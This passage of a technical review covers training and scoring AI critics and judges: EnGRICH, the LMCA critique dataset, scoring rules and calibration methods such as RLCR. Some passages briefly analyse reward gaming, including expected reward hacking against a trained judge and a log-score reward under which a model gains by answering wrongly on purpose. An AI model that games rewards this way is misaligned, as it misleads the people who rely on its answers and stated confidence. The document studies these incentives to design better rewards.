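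GRPO has no training signal when every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong. *EnGRICH* then shows the critic the key points it missed or misstated in one of its critiques, without revealing the better answer, and prompts it to judge the pair again. If the new judgement is right, it replaces the old one in the group. The model that lists key points also continues training on pairs without human critiques. It receives a higher reward when its lists give higher scores to critiques that led to the right choice.

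The next table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two critics.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict reward only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict plus similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 compare the critics' main arguments with those of human reviewers. When the Gemma critic chose correctly, 17.1% of its critiques matched less than half of the human argument. Without the reward for key points, the figure was 25.8%. The better explanations also helped outside the benchmarks, where other models improved their answers more when they revised them with critiques from *EnGRICH*.

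The final test used the Gemma critics as rewards for training a 4-billion-parameter generator. The generator's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, was 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the critic that had learned from verdicts alone, and 87.1% after training with the *EnGRICH* critic. On AlpacaEval, the scores were 39.6% before training, 40.5% with the verdict-only critic and 42.8% with *EnGRICH*.

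## Scoring critiques when there is no answer key

When a critique addresses an argument in philosophy, strategy or policy, researchers can ask experts how good the critique itself is. Judging the revised text works better for code, which developers can run against tests, and for summaries, where a judge can often tell which of two is better. But if an author rewrites a defence of utilitarianism in response to an objection, nobody can look up whether the new version is closer to the truth.

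*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* is based on the idea that people can agree about an argument's quality while disagreeing about its conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total wellbeing, and Bob objects that the theory struggles when wellbeing is infinite. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that this objection is reasonable, but that it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. A critique is therefore easier to judge alongside the text it criticises.

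The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, or "positions", on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated 946 of them, and five other people rated smaller numbers. A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The raters do not see who wrote a critique, though they can often tell when a model did. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

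### Two similar critiques of one argument

Many philosophers hold that facts about what is never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. One position in LMCA offers a supposed counterexample with two premises that are meant to be purely factual: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

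According to two of the critiques, the premises contained an "ought" from the start. In the weak critique, it is in the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes. But that premise only reports a belief, and someone who rejects all moral claims could still accept it. In the strong critique, it is in the premise that all her beliefs are true. The argument works only if this premise means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

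The table shows Cooper's ratings of both critiques, along with the rating that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the weak one.

| | Strong critique (Cooper) | Weak critique (Cooper) | Weak critique (Opus 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

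Two other experts gave nearly the same ratings as Cooper. Opus 4's reasoning was that the premise about the belief "smuggles in normative content", which repeats the critique's mistake. Both critiques are clear and brief and address the argument's central point, so a judge has to follow the logic to tell them apart.

### What the seven scores mean

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would make Z true. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. An attack on both X and Y has a centrality of 1.

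Strength measures how well the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Only arguments about the issue itself count, so "most philosophers reject dualism" adds nothing. A critique also earns nothing for a point that anyone holding the position would already have considered, such as merely noting that a policy could have downsides. If a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest.

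Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true, counting those that don't matter to the position. Clarity measures whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1. Dead weight is the share of the text that adds no argument or clarification. The single-issue score records whether the critique raises only one objection, which describes the critique more than it measures its quality.

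For the overall score, raters multiply centrality by strength, then adjust for insight, precision, errors and padding. Good writing might raise a middling critique's score from 0.5 to 0.6. A critique that contains a perfect refutation but is otherwise confused and mistaken might get only 0.5.

### Why centrality and strength count as a product

Raters often agree about how much damage a critique does but disagree about how important its target is and how well the critique attacks it. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an extremely important test. It does fail the test, but the test isn't important. One rater could say that the critique attacks something central and does it badly, while another could say that it proves a minor point.

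Four experts rated a critique of approval voting in the dataset, and two of them scored its centrality and strength differently but reached nearly the same product. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, a product of 0.34, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94, a product of 0.32. Both gave the critique 0.35 overall. The researchers therefore compare only the products when they measure agreement, whether between experts or between an expert and a model.

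The product of centrality and strength also doesn't change when a critique adds an argument that fails. In the example with X and Y, a critique that refutes X and ignores Y has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. If it also attacks Y without success, its centrality rises to 1 and its strength falls to 1/3, so the product is still 1/3. The failed attack counts against correctness instead.

### Two losses for scoring a judge

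The dataset tests judges by comparing their ratings with the experts'. One loss looks only at ranking. For two critiques of the same position, let the expert's overall scores be $r_i > r_j$ and the judge's be $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$. The loss for the pair is

$$(r_i - r_j)\times\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j\\ 1 & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j\end{cases}$$

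The researchers average this over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05.

| | Judge's scores | Pair in the wrong order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 |
| Judge B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 / 3 = 0.267 |

Both judges get one pair in three wrong, but judge B's mistake is much worse because it ranks a poor critique above an excellent one. Judge A may not have made a mistake, since a gap of 0.05 could easily be noise in the expert's ratings. Without the weighting, the score for a position with one good critique and many worthless ones would mostly depend on whether the judge reproduced arbitrary differences among the worthless ones.

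The ranking loss can't use positions with only one critique, and it ignores whether a score of 0.9 means the same to the judge as to the expert. The other loss compares the scores directly. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the expert's score and the judge's, it is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

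For Opus 4's rating of the weak Aunt Dahlia critique, the overall scores and the products each differ by 0.9, and the correctness scores differ by 1. The loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, out of a maximum of 1.

If the expert gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the formula changes to

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}}$$

An expert who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably score its strength or correctness, so in that case the loss counts only the clarity and overall scores. For example, if the expert gives 0.3 for clarity and 0.1 overall, and the judge gives 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40.

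This loss adds up differences without squaring them, so it can reward exaggeration, as unsquared differences do in forecasting. Squared error avoids that problem but rewards cautious ratings.

### How far experts agree

To measure agreement, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They worked independently at first, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique, not because others disagreed. The table shows how far the ratings were from the experts' final average, using the loss that compares scores directly.

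| Ratings | Loss |
|---|---|
| Experts' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts' ratings after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favours the experts because the average includes each expert's own final ratings. A separate comparison, against Cooper's first ratings of 209 critiques, avoids this problem. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 and GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208, so the gap between the model and the expert was smaller but still clear.

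Ratings also improved without discussion when Cooper rechecked most of the 52 critiques before seeing the other experts' scores. This cut the distance between Cooper's ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could also consult ratings from language models during this check, but found them much less useful than rereading the critique.

Most of the large disagreements arose because the experts interpreted the texts differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, their scores were within 0.3 of one another in nearly all of these cases. In one case, they came to agree on a critique's strength while holding opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea behind the dataset.

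Raters still disagreed widely about three critiques. One challenged the position that only outside interference can make a person unfree. It compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that the two are equally unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing the raters found the comparison. Another critique objected that forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods would violate people's right to choose where they live. Its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether a supporter of the policy would already have considered this objection.

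The experts also found strength scores in the middle of the scale harder to justify than extreme ones. They could usually explain why a critique deserved 0.01 and not 0.1, but sometimes had no concrete reason for a difference of 0.2 between middle scores. The researchers acknowledge that a different group of raters might have agreed less.

### How models compare

In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking loss, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random scores had a loss of 0.173, so GPT-5 made a little under half the weighted errors of random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company.

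Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, which adds extended reasoning before the answer, made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so the test doesn't show that reasoning is useless. The researchers suspect that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skills learned there don't carry over to philosophical arguments.

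Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now reports LMCA results on a different measure. It correlates a model's overall ratings with the experts' average and multiplies the result by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were well below that level, and loosely estimated that they would begin to approach it in about a year. Claude Opus 5 led their wider index with a score of 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA counts for 60% of that index, and tests of consistency and decision theory make up the rest.

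The correlation is easier to interpret than the ranking loss, but it also compares critiques of different positions. Landesberg's best-of-N tests showed that a judge can correlate well overall and still choose badly among answers to the same prompt. LMCA has a similar weakness. Its model-written critiques are disproportionately poor and the researchers' own long critiques are nearly always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the writing style.

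Cooper and colleagues also use the dataset to score new critiques. One model writes a critique of a position that already has, say, three rated critiques. Another model sees the rubric and those three critiques with their ratings, then rates the new one. They describe the results as fairly accurate but give no figures. This method would let developers reward a critic for its arguments without an expert reading each critique.

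### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes an attempt to improve a judge using the experts' ratings. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. They used the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, as its score, so they did not have to sample several judgements. Asking only for a digit also suited the data, because the experts had given many ratings but few explanations that a model could learn to imitate.

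The training target spreads probability over the ten digits in a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the centre is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, for example, the target is about 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and 5% each on 5 and 9. With *q*(*k*) as the target for digit *k* and *p*(*k*) as the judge's probability, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{9} q(k)\log p(k)$$

If the researchers had trained only the judge's average rating, the judge could have matched a middling expert rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve prevents this. It also penalises near misses less than large errors, which makes sense because the experts' own ratings are uncertain.

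The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training lowered the ranking loss on new critiques every time. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote out its reasoning and rated each critique three times.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The next table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

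| Author of the critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

A judge could reach 0% by lowering all its scores, but that would not have improved its ranking loss. A more serious concern is that it may have learned to penalize the fluent, confident style of model-written text, which the original model may have scored too highly. The dataset also made the problem look somewhat worse, because its model-written critiques were selected partly because other judges overrated them.

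The researchers had the judge rate reworded critiques to test whether it relied on style. It kept its advantage over the original model, so it had not simply memorised the wording of bad critiques. It could still be using cues that rewording doesn't remove, such as the kinds of objection models tend to raise.

Results were less consistent on Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. Longer training may fix this. An experiment on one test set compared the ranking loss after three and twelve passes through the training data.

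| | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run used only 262 training critiques, compared with 343 in the shorter one. A few hundred ratings can therefore make a large difference, at least on critiques from the same dataset. The researchers have not yet used the judge to train a generator, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem if they do.

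### When honest reviewing earns the best score

A judge that agrees with experts can still reward a critic for bluffing. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in university courses where students review one another's homework. A language model can score each student's review by comparing it with an instructor's review of the same work. But students may then score higher on average by inventing comments than by admitting that they don't know.

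To score a student's written review, a language model first turns it into a set of forecasts. The model lists the points that instructors made about the assignment, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then labels the review as agreeing, disagreeing or giving no opinion on each point. A proper scoring rule compares these forecasts with the instructor's review.

Suppose the base case is correct in only 20% of submissions. If a correct statement scored 1 and a wrong one 0, a student could write "the base case is wrong" without reading the homework and score 0.8 on average. The V-shaped rule, one of the rules Lu and colleagues test, removes this advantage.

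| What the review says | Score if the base case is correct | Score if it is wrong | Expected score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It is wrong | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework gains nothing by guessing, while one who has read it and knows the answer can expect a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. The rule gives a higher score for noticing a correct base case because that finding is rarer.

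The guarantee of honesty depends on assumptions about the students and the language model. Students must either know whether a point holds or know only how often it holds, which Lu and colleagues say fits the reviews in their data. The model must read the instructor's review correctly and must not misread a student's opinion more than half the time. If the model chooses unimportant points, honesty is still the best strategy, but the scores are a poor measure of the review's quality.

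Proper scores can also differ greatly from instructors' grades. Across 516 student reviews of 22 assignments, the average of the V-shaped scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the instructors' grades. Lu and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.72 by adjusting the scores for each point to match the grades as closely as possible, while keeping the constraints that make honest reviewing the best strategy. There were only about 23 reviews per assignment, so the result needs testing on larger classes.

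The method would be harder to apply to philosophical critiques because it needs many texts on the same question to work out how often each point holds, and a position in LMCA may be the only one of its kind. The rule also treats the instructor's review as correct. A critic that expected the instructor to be mistaken would score higher by predicting the mistake than by pointing it out, and a sound objection that no instructor had raised would get no credit. An expert who rates each critique directly, as in LMCA, can give credit for a new objection.

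## When a critic's confidence is wrong

A proper scoring rule can also test a critic that outputs probabilities. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and a critic's verdict is right 80% of the time, whether the verdict is "correct" or "incorrect". The critic could output these verdicts as 1 and 0, which imply certainty, or as 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares these choices with two others.

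| What the critic states | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

Lower is better in every column. A critic that states 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.20 if it is right 80% of the time. Stating 0.2 or 0.8 instead gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which the first critic overstates its confidence. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for a single mistake at a stated probability of 0 or 1. Developers therefore often keep stated probabilities slightly above 0 and below 1.

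The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the texts into bins by stated probability, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average stated probability with the share of its texts that are good:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share good}_b - \text{average stated}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. If 60 of 100 texts score about 0.9 but only 75% of them are good, and the other 40 score about 0.3 and 30% of them are good, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

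A critic that gives every text the same score, the average rate of good texts, has an ECE of zero because all the texts fall in one bin, where the predicted and actual rates match. But its scores can't distinguish good texts from bad. The last row of the table shows this problem in both the Brier and log scores.

ECE can also fall when a critic's confidence hasn't improved. If a critic always claims 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a version of ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

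Overconfidence changes the strength of the feedback as well as the number a user sees. The scores of accepted and rejected answers differ by 1 when the critic states only 0 or 1, but by 0.6 when it is calibrated. Under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the overconfident scores make the advantages, which weight the policy update, 1.67 times as large. A lower learning rate could largely offset this if the critic were equally overconfident on every prompt. If its overconfidence varies, the prompts where it is most overconfident have too much influence on the policy.

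### Repairing the scores afterwards

The simplest repairs leave the critic alone and convert its scores with a formula fitted to labelled examples. They work on the logit of a probability *p*, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number, *T*. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, uses two numbers:

$$p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

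Developers typically choose the numbers that give the best log score on the labelled examples, as *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) explains. The table shows the effect of a temperature of 2 and of two Platt fits that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, one for their company's critic and one for an ordinary language model used as a judge.

| Original probability | Temperature of 2 | Platt, company's critic (*a* = 1.036, *b* = −0.556) | Platt, ordinary judge (*a* = 0.718, *b* = −0.799) |
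|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5 but leaves 0.5 itself unchanged, so it can't correct a critic that is too generous throughout. Platt scaling can correct this because *b* shifts all the scores in one direction. More flexible formulas are not always better. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that a single temperature worked better than Platt variants with many more parameters on most image and document classification tasks.

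These conversions don't change the order of the scores if *T* and *a* are positive, so they can correct a cut-off but not a bad ranking. This is why recalibration barely changed the choices in Landesberg's best-of-N tests. Scalar reward models need such a conversion before their scores can be treated as probabilities. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied σ to a public reward model's raw scores, the average was 0.90, although only 47% of the answers were correct.

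A judge may also favour whichever option comes first, whether it is comparing two answers or labelling a single answer "correct" or "incorrect". Averaging its probabilities over both orders of the options removes this error, but the judge has to read every answer twice. Without this averaging, the ordinary judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, while the company's critic lost at most 0.8.

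Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, combined both repairs to rate 55 chatbots. Judges graded pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. When the researchers counted every comparison as a win, a loss or a tie, the judges ranked the chatbots nearly as people did, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. But the ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge, on a scale where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. The judges rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

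Kargi and Salinas attribute this to counting a narrow 9-to-8 win as much as an 8-to-2 win. They replaced the win or loss with the probability σ(β × score gap), where σ is the logistic function and β is fitted to data. With β at 0.5, for example, a one-point gap becomes a 62% chance of winning and a six-point gap becomes 95%. The resulting ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 17.9 points.

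### Matching grades to human grades

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 doesn't state probabilities, but it can still be too generous. Quantile matching replaces each of its grades with the human grade at the same position in the distribution:

$$g(j) = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{judge}}(j)\big)$$

where *F* is the share of texts that receive a given grade or lower. The next table works through an invented example.

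| Grade | Judge: this grade or lower | People: this grade or lower | Judge's grade becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 2 |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The judge gave 70% of the texts a 4 or lower, and people gave 70% a 3 or lower, so the formula changes the judge's 4 to a 3. No text ends up with a 4, because the formula can't separate texts that the judge graded the same.

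*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting grades, using four judge models and five datasets with human ratings. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the typical difference from the human grade by 31%, to 0.53 points, although a method guided by a few labelled examples did slightly better on this measure (0.52). Quantile matching's main advantage was reproducing the spread of human grades. The researchers work at Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and one of the datasets comes from earlier work by Subasic.

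A modest number of labels provided most of the benefit. Stopping after 200 examples typically gave results 5% to 6% worse than the best point in the same run, and stopping after 100 made them about 9% worse. More labels did not help on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric and none of the methods calibrated the judges well. A single conversion can't fit a judge that is generous on some kinds of task and strict on others.

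The median rank correlation between the judges and people was 0.494 both before and after adjustment. Matching the distribution of human grades doesn't show that the individual grades are right, because a judge that assigned grades at random could match it perfectly.

### Keeping costs out of the training loss

Some mistakes matter more than others. Releasing an unsafe bicarbonate dose is far worse than withholding a safe one. A developer can build this difference into the critic's training loss, or train the critic to state honest probabilities and put the difference into the later cut-off. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for the second approach. If a wrong release costs $c_{FP}$ and a wrong refusal costs $c_{FN}$, the developer should release an answer when its probability of being safe is at least

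$$\tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Weighting the two kinds of error 99 to 1 gives a cut-off of 0.99. If the weighting later changes to 9 to 1, the cut-off drops to 0.90 and the critic needs no retraining. The cut-off for abstaining is calculated the same way.

Weighting the log loss 99 to 1 and using a cut-off of 0.5 should release the same answers, if the critic learns equally well from both losses. The critic would then minimize its expected loss by stating 0.50 for an answer that has a 99% chance of being safe, 0.08 for one with a 90% chance and 0.01 for one with a 50% chance.

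Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested that assumption on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They weighted a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. One version was trained with those weights, while the other was trained without them and had its predictions adjusted afterwards. The second version did better on the weighted loss in every run and after every pass through the data. They found the same pattern in a standard image classification task.

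The proposed explanation is that a loss affects what a model learns as well as the probabilities it outputs. Heavy weights in the loss push nearly all predictions towards one end of the scale, so telling a 50% case from a 90% case lowers the loss by less. Training then does less to teach the model the features that distinguish the two cases, and adjusting its predictions afterwards can't recover a distinction it never learned.

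Gans turns this explanation into a theorem. If the weights make information less valuable to the model during training, a model trained with a proper scoring rule is at least as useful for every later decision about the same yes/no outcome. For the weighted log loss, Gans shows that this condition holds only if neither weight is above 1, so weights of 1 and 1/99 satisfy it, but weights of 99 and 1 do not. The overall size of the weights matters because training also penalizes complexity, and those penalties do not grow with the weights. Gans allows an exception for people who find it hard to apply the right cut-off themselves, though this matters less when a program makes the decision.

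Neither study tested a critic of language model text. Separation also relies on good calibration at the ends of the scale. If only 90% of the answers that a critic scores at 0.99 are safe, a cut-off of 0.99 lets through ten times as many unsafe answers as the developer intended. Such high scores can be rare, so checking them may take many labelled examples.

### Five honest rules, five different models

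Many scoring rules are proper, so a designer still has to choose among them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to forecast news events, such as whether US consumer prices would rise by at least 4% over a year. The model read news from before a cut-off date, reasoned and stated a probability. The researchers trained it on 7,076 questions with known outcomes and tested it on 965 others. They changed only the reward between runs. Every run left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can undermine a proper scoring rule.

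All five rules make honesty the best strategy, but they differ in how much they reward each improvement. If an event happens, raising the forecast from 0.02 to 0.10 improves the log score by 1.61, about seven times as much as raising it from 0.40 to 0.50. The same two changes improve the Brier score by 0.15 and 0.11. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. The other two rules belong to the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors among low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts more on errors near 0.5.

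| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| *Always stating 28.5%* | *0.204* | *0.598* | *0* | *0.5* |

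The last row shows calculated results for a forecaster that gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of test events that happened. It has the best calibration error in the table and the worst results on every other measure.

All five rewards improved the Brier score. Training on the log score gave the lowest calibration error of the trained models, and training on the Brier score gave the best ranking. In a statistical breakdown of the errors, more of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from better use of relevant information, while the log-trained model had less random variation between forecasts. Averaging several forecasts would remove much of that variation anyway, so the log-trained model's advantage matters most when a system acts on a single forecast.

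Most of these results come from one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall scores were not consistent, but the two rules still led to different kinds of error. The runs also used different amounts of computation, since the average response ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8). The evidence shows that the choice of rule can matter, but it is not enough to recommend one rule for every critic.

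### Teaching a generator to state its confidence

A generator can also critique its own answers by stating how likely each is to be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this confidence less reliable. When Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with pass/fail rewards, its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident.

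Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, adds a Brier term to the usual reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and an answer key determines whether the answer is correct (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0). The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*. The expected penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An answer with an 80% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence.

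The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Replacing the Brier term with the log score would bring this problem back, because the log score's penalties can exceed the one point available for a correct answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. The model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

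Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also shows average results on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
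| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but slightly lowered accuracy. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. In mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate confidence model matched that calibration error and was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.78 against 0.67).

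*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that RLCR gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, so developers still have to check calibration on new data. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' model could give several incompatible answers to one question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict when a model is overconfident. In their tests, RLCR reduced accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. But the competition has only 30 problems, and RLCR did better than the same baseline on three of the five test sets. Its average accuracy across all five was 56.5%. A model trained only for correctness averaged 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it did not.

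Their remedy is to reward each part of the response separately. Correctness determines the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens, and calibration determines it for the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence combines whether that answer was correct with the share of correct answers in its group. Average accuracy was 60.8%, and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also separates the two parts, after finding that ordinary GRPO could do badly with a log-score reward for confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a combined reward but asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

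Open-ended text has no answer key to supply *c*. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give its answers on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They alternated between reinforcement learning, which rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions, and direct training on GPT-5.4's scores, which changed only the predictions. On difficult chat prompts, a measure of agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.517 to 0.609, compared with 0.547 for an adapted version of RLCR. The method used only 160 different training examples. However, its target is GPT-5.4's opinion, so a model can predict that opinion accurately and still misjudge the quality of its own text.

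### Calibrated probabilities as a reward

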